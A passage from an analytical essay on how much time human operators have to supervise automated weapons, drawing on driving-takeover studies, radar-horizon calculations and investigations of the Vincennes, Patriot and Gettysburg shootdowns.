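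Drivers given a longer warning generally take longer to respond and then drive better, so the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds partly reflects how urgent the experimenters made the situation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a visual signal. They responded more slowly if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age.

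In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang stress that the meta-analysis measured takeover time, not takeover quality. A fast response may just be a careless one, as in laboratory choices. According to Liang and colleagues, the benefit of more warning time levels off, and drivers may dismiss a very early takeover request as a false alarm.

### When the picture is ten seconds old

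A person can understand a display perfectly and still be wrong about the world if the display is out of date. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested this for the Canadian military with a modified computer game. Participants guarded a checkpoint as computer-controlled soldiers passed one at a time, and had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could tell the two apart by uniform, weapon, gait and whether the soldier was aiming his rifle.

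In the first experiment, 24 people did this without help, with a device on their rifle that showed a blue light when they checked a friendly soldier, and with a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers as blue dots. They shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friendly soldiers with either aid than without help, and neither aid was clearly better.

In the second experiment, another 24 people had the map in all four rounds. It showed live positions in the first and last rounds, but positions from ten seconds earlier in the middle two. With the old positions, participants still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends, even in the round in which the researchers had told them about the delay.

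The likely reason is that a friend had moved away from his dot on the map. A soldier walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, so the map shows his old position and nobody at his current one. A participant who looks up from the map may take him for an enemy. If she knows about the delay, she has reason to distrust the map, but she still doesn't know where her friends are. The warned round always came after the unwarned one, so habit may also have contributed.

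The five-second proposal also cites this experiment, but the ten seconds were the age of the information, not time for thinking. Looking at the delayed map for longer would not have made the positions any newer. Bryant and Smith didn't analyse response times because they couldn't tell when a participant had first noticed a soldier. They call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary" and their simulator low-fidelity, so the result shows that outdated positions can be dangerous but not how old they can safely be.

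*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* also reports accuracy and speed separately, in a test of an identification aid fitted to an M16 rifle. The aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets the participants shot, but not how many enemy targets they missed. Using the aid caused no practical increase in reaction time.

### Long watches and simultaneous alarms

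Participants in most of these experiments knew that something would happen soon, whereas the supervisor of an automatic weapon may watch for hours before anything does. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators seemed to miss more submarines late in a patrol. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by asking people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. His results, published in 1948, showed that people missed jumps more often after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch.

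Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It may be partly a loss of attention, but people also become less willing to report a doubtful signal when they have seen few real ones. Rest would help restore attention, while an operator who has become too reluctant to report may need occasional test signals. Liang and colleagues point out that long, passive monitoring can leave a driver mentally tired without making her drowsy, and that either state makes it harder to regain situation awareness.

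If designers require the supervisor to watch continuously, her attention will probably decline. But if they let her do other work until an alarm sounds, she has to rebuild her understanding of the situation, as the drivers did.

When a second signal arrives before a person has responded to the first, the second response is usually late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Alan Welford proposed in 1952 that people can choose only one response at a time, so they can't begin choosing the second until they have chosen the first.

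Suppose that seeing a signal takes 100 ms, choosing a response 200 ms and pressing a key 100 ms. A person would then respond to a single signal in 400 ms. If a second signal appears 100 ms after the first, the person has seen it by 200 ms but cannot start the second choice until the first ends at 300 ms. They finish the second key press at 600 ms, which is 500 ms after the second signal. If the signals are at least 200 ms apart, this model predicts no delay. Researchers still disagree about whether the second choice waits or just proceeds more slowly, and practice can shorten the delay.

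A tenth of a second rarely matters to an operator who has a minute, but similar waits can be longer. If two unfamiliar tracks appear at once and each takes eight seconds of her full attention to understand, she will need about sixteen seconds for both. Switching between them does not reduce the total, and may increase it if she has to remind herself each time where she was.

### From drivers to weapon operators

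The most useful thing designers of weapon systems can learn from the driving studies is the order in which people build up a picture of a situation. A radar operator, like a driver, has to find objects before she can follow them, and she will know most about those she looks at most. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment on simulated air-traffic control in which people who looked at an aircraft more often could answer more questions about it. Crowding probably matters too, because people can follow up to about five moving objects at once in simple laboratory tasks, and a busy radar screen may show many more.

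The number of seconds drivers needed does not apply to radar operators. A radar screen can display a track's speed as a number, so an operator may learn at a glance what the drivers were still working out after 20 seconds. She may also have followed the track for several minutes before the machine prompts her for a decision. For both reasons, she could understand the situation faster than a driver who has just looked up from a film.

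Other differences would slow the operator down. A driver recognizes other cars and can usually assume that their drivers want to avoid a collision. The operator may have to work out what an object is and whether its crew intends to attack, and the crew may be trying to deceive her. She may also need to wait for a radio reply or a report from another ship.

Expertise can speed up recognition, but experts still need time. In a 1988 experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, radiologists saw chest X-rays for a quarter of a second. They detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones, compared with 98 and 74 per cent when they could look for as long as they wanted. An experienced analyst might likewise recognise a tank in a satellite picture at a glance, but she would be more likely to miss subtle signs that it was a decoy or that people were sheltering beside it.

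## How much time do fast weapons leave for a decision?

A rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away arrives in about a third of a second, too soon for anyone inside to recognise it and respond. A warship's crew might have ten seconds to decide whether to shoot at a fast missile, but several minutes for a slow drone. The time available depends on how far away the crew can detect the weapon, how fast it travels and how long their own equipment takes.

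### Calculating the decision window

The time budget runs from the detection of a threat to the last moment at which firing would still work. That moment comes well before the threat arrives, because the defending missile or bullet needs time to fly out and meet it. The radar, the computer and the launcher use up part of the budget too. What remains for a person is the decision window:

decision window = time for the threat to reach the interception point − interceptor's flight time − delays in detection, classification and launch

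A rocket travelling at 300 metres per second hits a vehicle 100 metres away in 100/300 = 0.33 s. Even before subtracting any delays, that is less than the 0.384 s that popular accounts give for a recognition reaction. The 0.384 s figure is unreliable, but police officers who were already aiming at a suspect also took longer than 0.33 s to fire, at about 0.39 s.

TRADOC's *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976), a US Army training bulletin, explains that a small charge launches the grenade at 117 metres per second. A rocket motor ignites about 11 metres from the launcher and accelerates it to 294 metres per second. Even if the grenade reached full speed the instant the motor ignited, it would need 0.40 s to cover 100 metres. From 300 metres, the firing distance set by Soviet doctrine, it would need about 1.1 s. A crew member who happened to be looking the right way might press a button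 in that time, but the countermeasure would still have to reach the rocket.

### A missile over the horizon

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see it follows from Pythagoras. If the radar is at height h and the Earth's radius is R, the distance d to the horizon satisfies

(R + h)² = R² + d²

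Because h is tiny compared with R, d is very nearly √(2Rh). Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, and engineers usually allow for this by setting R to four-thirds of the Earth's true radius, or about 8,500 km. With h in metres and d in kilometres, the formula becomes d = 4.12 × √h.

The missile has a horizon of its own, so the two distances add up. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the radar horizon is

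4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 27.6 km

In this illustrative case, the crew wants to destroy the missile 5 km from the ship, the ship's interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, and the machines need 10 seconds in total.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from the horizon to 5 km out | 75.5 s | 25.2 s |
| Interceptor flies 5 km | −5.6 s | −5.6 s |
| Machine delays | −10 s | −10 s |
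| Decision window | about 60 s | about 10 s |

The second missile is three times as fast as the first but leaves a sixth as much time for a decision, because the interceptor and the machines take as long as before.

These windows allow for one shot. To leave time for a second shot after a miss, the first interception attempt has to happen further out. If it takes 5 s to see that the first shot has missed, allowing for a second reduces the window against the slower missile from 60 s to about 46 s. Against the faster missile, there isn't enough time for both shots even if the machines and the crew decide instantly.

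Detecting the missile earlier helps more than speeding up the crew. Raising the radar from 20 to 40 metres extends its horizon to about 35 km, which adds 8.5 s to the window for the faster missile, nearly doubling it. A radar on an aircraft could add much more time.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, consider hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Writing for a defence contractor, they describe "cycle times" that approach zero but give no measured times. For a sea-skimming missile at 1,700 metres per second, the formula gives a window of about −2 s, so the ship could not stop the missile 5 km out even if nobody had to approve the shot. High speed does not by itself leave a crew with no time, because a missile at high altitude would appear above the horizon much sooner.

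### Machines that fire without waiting

Tanks and other armoured vehicles can carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire something at it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identified 17 models. All of them were designed to do this without human involvement, because there is no time for a person to approve or supervise each shot.

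According to SIPRI, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in 0.5 milliseconds can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. Reaction time alone does not easily explain the 400 metres, because a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds. The figure must include other delays or assume a much faster missile. SIPRI took both figures from Feickert's 2016 report for the US Congress, *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, and had difficulty finding reaction times for individual systems.

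The crew can still switch the system off, and their main decision is whether to have it on when infantry or civilians are close to the vehicle, since many of these systems use explosive rounds. SIPRI lists the danger to people nearby among the reasons the United States had never formally adopted such a system. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Army began a hurried programme in 2017 to install and test three of them, including the Israeli Trophy system on its Abrams tanks.

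Ships carry close-in guns as a last line of defence. The American Phalanx gun was developed after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship and how fast it is going, and the gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds. SIPRI assumes that such guns normally fire unless a person stops them, though it found little public information about the rules for their use. These guns usually have no equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. Speed and direction are good evidence that an object is a missile, but they are less reliable when a friendly aircraft might fly towards the ship at a similar speed.

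Armed forces also use Phalanx on land against rockets and mortar shells. A mortar shell gives the defenders more time than a rocket fired from across the street because it follows a high arc. In a hypothetical example, a shell fired at 200 metres per second and an angle of 60 degrees stays in the air for about 35 s, ignoring air resistance. If the radar detects it after 5 s, the computer needs another 5 s, and the gun must open fire 6 s before impact, a person has about 19 s to decide. A shorter or flatter shot would leave less time. The computer can predict where the shell will land, so much of the person's task is to make sure that no aircraft is in the line of fire.

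Longer-range systems can wait for approval more often. SIPRI reports that crews of Patriot and the Israeli Iron Dome choose a mode based on how imminent the threat is. The Aegis combat system on American warships uses its fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. SIPRI gives a time of 6 s from detection to launch for Rapier, then Britain's main air-defence missile, but doesn't separate the operator's time from the machine's. It gives no decision times for Phalanx, Patriot or Aegis.

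*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, argues that human approval can become a "time-restricted veto" when a system operates at machine speed. The calculation supports this for the faster sea-skimming missile, since an operator with ten seconds can do little more than accept or reject the machine's assessment. With 60 seconds, she could look at the track's history and call another ship. The same system can therefore leave enough time for a real decision against one threat and almost none against another.

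### Nine to fifteen seconds in the Red Sea

The most detailed public statements about decision times in combat come from US Navy officers who fought the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Defense One (2025), said the Houthis attacked American warships 170 times in 15 months.

In a CBS broadcast from early 2024, Cooper said that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down an approaching ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS *Mason*, gave the same range in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, and added that his ship could detect the missiles when they were one to two minutes away. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes Commander Jeremy Robertson,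 captain of the USS *Carney*, as saying that it took nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish".

These figures come from interviews, and nobody has published the measurements behind them. Cooper and Smith appeared in the same programme, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The officers may also have meant different things. Smith was describing his own decision as captain, while Robertson's "start to finish" may include the work of his crew.

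The figures are at least plausible. Cooper put the missiles' speed at about 3,000 miles per hour, or 1,340 metres per second, so a missile one minute away is about 80 km from the ship. Suppose the ship intercepts it 20 km out, with the same 900 metres-per-second interceptor and 10 s of machine delay as before. The missile takes 45 s to reach that point and the interceptor takes 22 s, which leaves 45 − 22 − 10 = 13 s for a decision. With two minutes' warning, the same assumptions leave 73 s. The officers may have been describing the tighter cases, or only the time left to the captain after his crew has assessed the missile.

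These missiles were faster than both sea-skimming missiles in the table, but they gave more warning than the faster of those two, which would hit the ship about 31 s after crossing the horizon. Ballistic missiles climb high, so radar can detect them from much further away.

Robertson's crew had to answer three fairly narrow questions: whether the missile was coming towards them, whether it was within reach of their weapons, and whether any sailors were out on deck. A serving officer interviewed in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) said he recognised missiles by their speed and because they came out of Yemen. Drones were harder to identify because they "just act like airplanes", and an aeroplane may be friendly.

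A drone gives the crew more time for this harder question, over seven minutes if it flies at 50 metres per second and the table's other assumptions hold. They can watch how it moves, ask other ships about it or check whether a friendly aircraft should be there, but they may need all of that time. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that the radar or its operators sometimes "swap tracks", attaching a friendly jet's identity to a nearby drone or the other way round, so somebody has to check each one again.

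False signals also take up time. The same former captain described long lines on the radar that look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots (about 400 metres per second) and then vanish. In the illustrative case, a real missile at that speed would leave about 41 s. Waiting ten seconds to see whether the line disappears uses about a quarter of that. Dismissing such lines without waiting saves time, but he feared that crews who did so routinely might one day dismiss a real missile.

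Crews can do some of the work before a missile appears. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez said in the CBS broadcast that a Houthi surveillance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before an attack. A crew that sees one can clear the deck and study nearby aircraft. According to Defense One, Cooper also described ships sending data to headquarters and adjusting their radar and tactics in the hours before they sailed into danger. The captain's nine seconds came after this preparation, so they don't show how long someone who had just sat down at the screen would need.

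### Several threats at once

An operator has less time to decide about each missile when she has to deal with several at once. If each one needs 8 s of her full attention, she can assess seven in a 60 s window but only one in a 10 s window.

Threats form a queue when they arrive faster than an operator can decide about them. Suppose a missile appears every 4 s, the operator needs 6 s for each decision, and she must finish each decision within 10 s of the missile appearing. She finishes the first decision 6 s after that missile appears. The second missile has already waited 2 s when she turns to it, so she finishes 8 s after it appeared. She finishes the third after 10 s, just in time, and the fourth after 12 s, which is too late. The delay grows by 2 s with each missile, even though she works at the same speed throughout and may make no mistakes.

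Equipment also limits defense, since a ship can guide only so many interceptors at once and carries a limited number of them. The larger figures in brochures mostly describe equipment capacity. SIPRI, for example, reports that the Russian S-400 can track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at a time, but these figures don't measure how many targets a person could review.

A warship's combat information centre has between 10 and 20 sailors on watch, who can divide the tracks among themselves. Two operators who take four tracks each get through eight unrelated tracks in half the time one would need. But the crew also has to agree with other ships on what each track is. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that one participant can impose an identification on a shared track over the data link even when another disagrees. He called checking a couple of aircraft hard, 15 aircraft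 "really hard", and 15 aircraft mixed with missiles and drones "very, very hard". In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter during a sustained drone and missile attack.

The number of weapons in an attack is a poor guide to how many a crew had to deal with at once. Nieberg reports that on 26 December 2023 the USS *Laboon*, with help from fighter jets, brought down 12 drones, three ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles in ten hours. That averages one weapon every 35 minutes, but some moments would have been far busier if the weapons came in bursts. When Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) appeared, most reported interceptions had involved one or two targets, and the naval analyst Jan van Tol said it remained to be seen how crews would handle larger salvos. If the missile in the headline flew at 300 metres per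 second, it came within about six seconds of the ship.

A computer can put the most urgent threats first, which helps the operator use her time well but doesn't give her more of it. If the attack is large enough, she has to approve several targets together, leave some unanswered or let the system fire without her.

### Deadlines that people choose

A ship about to be hit by a missile cannot wait another minute to respond, but most attacks on people and vehicles have no such deadline. According to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises SIPRI's findings, existing weapons that could select and attack targets alone were mostly defensive, and armed forces intended them to act alone only when people would be too slow. The one known offensive exception was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a target.

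A loitering weapon with half an hour of fuel gives its operator up to half an hour to study what it has found. Suppose it finds a truck that will reach a town in ten minutes. If the operator must not attack inside the town, she has at most ten minutes to decide, minus the time the weapon needs to reach the truck. A headquarters may have good military reasons for setting a 20-second deadline so that it can move on to the next target, but the truck's speed doesn't require a deadline that short.

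Some attacks have a real deadline. If the truck carries a missile that its crew is about to launch, a ten-minute review could lead to deaths. If the truck is about to disappear into a forest, the operator may lose her only chance to hit it. She may have the same amount of time in both cases, but missing the deadline is much worse in the first. A commander might therefore accept a hastier check to prevent a launch, but not to avoid losing sight of an empty truck.

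Defensive weapons also differ in how much time they leave for a decision. SIPRI describes robotic sentry guns, which resemble a ship's close-in guns but are mainly for use against people. Someone who walks towards a fence at 1.4 metres per second takes about 12 minutes to cover a kilometre. A guard could use that time to look through a camera, shout a warning or send somebody out to meet him. If the person has a rifle and starts shooting, the guard has only seconds, but the shooting is new evidence of what the person intends.

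Even against missiles, people choose some of the conditions that determine how long they have to respond. Each extra 100 km between a ship and the coast adds about 75 s to the time available against a ballistic missile, at the speed Cooper gave. A ship with a higher radar or an aircraft overhead can detect sea-skimming missiles sooner. The Navy kept its destroyers close to Yemen to protect merchant ships, which left the destroyers' captains less time to respond once a missile was launched.

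## What did air-defence crews do with the time they had?

In the mistaken shootdowns that investigators have timed, the crews had far more time than a person needs to react. The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* tracked an Iranian airliner for seven minutes before firing at it in 1988, and a Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at a British jet in 2003. Both crews misidentified the aircraft. More time could have helped them only if new evidence had arrived or someone had used the time to check the existing evidence.

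### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, used tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had recorded what the radar detected and which buttons the operators pressed. The main events, in Greenwich Mean Time, were:

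| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49–06:50 | 40 | The ship begins sending radio warnings; crew members hear a report of an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 15–16 | A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, sends the last warning; the captain then decides to fire |
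| 06:54 | 9 | The ship launches two missiles, which hit the airliner 8 miles away |

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the investigation and counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. The captain, W. Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. Crist estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft approached a range of ten miles.

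Rogers spent most of the four minutes on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship heeled sharply as it turned at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. He kept his display on the boats and relied on his officers to tell him about the aircraft.

### What the radar recorded and what the crew believed

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout, so the failure was in the assessment stage. The aircraft was climbing steadily inside its air corridor, and its transponder was sending the code the control tower had assigned. But Rogers's officers told him that an Iranian F-14 had left the corridor and was diving towards his ship at increasing speed.

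The mistake about the aircraft type probably began with a stray signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator on the *Vincennes* briefly received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had pointed the equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the airliner away from there. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship never received the code again, but the operator had already announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

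The report of a dive is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer helping to manage the air picture began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He feared that the gunboats were distracting his superiors, so he repeated the report whenever there was a gap on the internal circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening rejects data that don't fit, which is plausible but can't be tested after the event.

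The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have caught the mistaken report of a descent. He had the altitude on a read-out directly in front of him but passed on the report without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, which is little time to understand an unfamiliar situation but enough to check one number. To check it himself, Rogers would have had to look away from the large screens he was using, because they couldn't show altitude in real time.

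False information about the aircraft persisted after the shootdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the aircraft was diving, was outside its usual corridor and was flying at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty's investigation contradicted all three claims.

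### Would another minute have saved the airliner?

Rogers had already delayed his decision by about two minutes. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and his air-defence adviser wanted him to, but he waited because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he would have expected from an attacking fighter. During the delay, his crew produced the false report of a dive, which made him more confident in his mistaken belief that the aircraft was hostile.

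The unanswered warnings also misled him. An attacker wouldn't answer them, but neither would an airline pilot who couldn't hear them or didn't realise they were for him. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* says the pilot was probably listening to air traffic control during the climb, not to the distress frequencies. According to the Navy's later report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, only one warning was clear enough, and the *Sides* sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

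Silence and a closing course had been better evidence of a threat a few months earlier, on 18 April, when another American ship, the USS *Wainwright*, fired at an aircraft that ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. That aircraft was an Iranian fighter. Rogers also knew about an intelligence warning of an attack over the American holiday weekend. But ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and Fogarty notes that there was no record of F-14s making bombing attacks. Had there been no gun battle, an aircraft leaving that airport would have been much more likely to be an airliner than an attacker. Flight 655 left 27 minutes after its scheduled time of 06:20, so a crew member who consulted the timetable might still not have recognised it.

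Crist and Crowe, who both reviewed the investigation, disagreed about how much the false dive mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because the crew would otherwise have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". If he was right, checking the altitude might not have saved the airliner, and the more important cause was the policy of treating an unidentified, approaching aircraft as hostile until proved otherwise.

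In 1987 Iraq mistakenly attacked an American frigate, the USS *Stark*, and in response the Navy made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them first. Crist and Crowe both defended Rogers's decision. They were judging a ship in their own chain of command, which is reason for some caution, but the data tapes support their account of how little time Rogers had at the end.

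An F-14 armed with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles of the ship to attack. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, so reaching that range would have taken over a minute more. A crew watching its altitude during that minute could have seen that it was not diving. But Rogers could not count on having that minute, because Iran also had Maverick missiles, which an aircraft could launch from up to 13 miles away, and the aircraft was about to get too close for the ship's own missiles. Freeing an officer to study the track earlier would have been safer than waiting longer at the end.

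### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot keeps an operator in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Hawley traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army could accept a high risk of mistakes there in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly and civilian aircraft, where a computer is more likely to misidentify something.

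When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because intercepting a ballistic missile was too complex and too fast for a person to control directly. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience level.

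Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, and Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". Operators could stop an engagement, but they couldn't easily let the computer handle the timing while they kept control of identification, for example. Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

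### The Tornado

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the supposed missile heading straight for the battery. Their equipment queried the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) system and received no reply, and the crew fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

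Several safeguards had failed before the crew made their decision. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, the Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board would have preferred narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Patriot follows fixed rules, and ARI points out that engineers can trace such a system's behaviour after an accident. In this case, the board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met.

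IFF failed on both sides. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew got no cockpit warning of it. Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but if the whole transponder had lost power, it couldn't have answered in that mode either.

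The battery was also short of outside information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the track as friendly.

The British board says the crew had "about one minute" to decide. Another figure, under ten seconds, supposedly comes from Hawley, but his account of the shootdown in *Patriot Wars* gives no number of seconds. The board's figure is the better one to use because the board had witness statements from British and American personnel and shared information with the US Army's investigations. The shorter figure might refer to one part of the engagement, but nobody can compare the two without knowing when the timing started.

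The board concluded that if this crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. A crew with two minutes and the same training might have fired just as soon. The actual crew also believed that a missile was aimed at them, which made waiting look dangerous, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire.

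### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired, so they told crews to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and process tracks as usual, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Soon the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible engagement and decide afterwards whether to fire. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

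The interceptor flew towards where the missile was supposed to be and switched on its seeker. It found a US Navy F-18 there instead and destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

The system first detected something that was not there. The standby arrangement was supposed to give people a chance to decide between detection and launch, but the director removed that chance by giving an order that he thought was only a preparation. Either he did not know which mode the batteries were in or he forgot under pressure.

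More time before the order might have exposed the false track, if the interference had cleared up or another radar had detected no missile. But the director still would not have known what his order would do. A system that required a separate authorisation after the launchers became ready would have given him the decision he expected to make. A crew could also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair. The board judged the evidence knowing that the track was false, which the director did not know at the time.

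After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule gave another person a chance to catch a mistake, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to get permission. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

### Hawley's diagnosis

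Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 he asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment, and his question led to Hawley's study of the shootdowns.

Hawley concluded that people are bad at the job the Army had given crews, which was to watch a computer that rarely needs intervention and correct it when it goes wrong. Like drivers taking over an automated car, an operator may spend much of the minute she has working out what is happening.

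Training was supposed to prepare crews for this but consisted largely of fixed drills. A crew that has practised only the standard response to a standard threat tends to fail in the same unusual cases as the computer. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Having an operator present satisfied the official requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined.

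Hawley warned about automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted what happened in 2003. He therefore had some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the British board used its own evidence to criticise the crew's training, and the Army's board also objected to "rote drills".

The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its identifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against missile salvos too large for operators to approve every shot. He recommends learning when to trust the system and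 training operators on difficult cases before they face one in combat.

### Two missiles from the Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that belonged to the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. It destroyed the first and narrowly missed the second. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the group, and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough.

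No published account gives the time the crew had between detecting the jets and firing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the 152-page investigation, reports earlier problems. The group never fully approved its air-defence plan for the night or sent it to every unit involved. Link 16, the data network that let ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., and IFF equipment had been unreliable for weeks.

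TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the Houthis responded to American air strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The carrier group reassigned some of its strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain. Later, as the aircraft returned, his crew came to believe they had all landed. The crew marked the two Super Hornets as unknown, then mistook them for cruise missiles.

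Assessment failed again, but for a different reason than on the *Vincennes*, where a console in the same room showed the correct altitude. The *Gettysburg*'s crew thought the systems for identifying friendly aircraft were working when they were not. If an operator believes that every friendly aircraft has landed and that IFF would identify any still flying, a jet displayed as unknown looks like an enemy. She could watch the same display for another 30 seconds and not discover that either belief is false.

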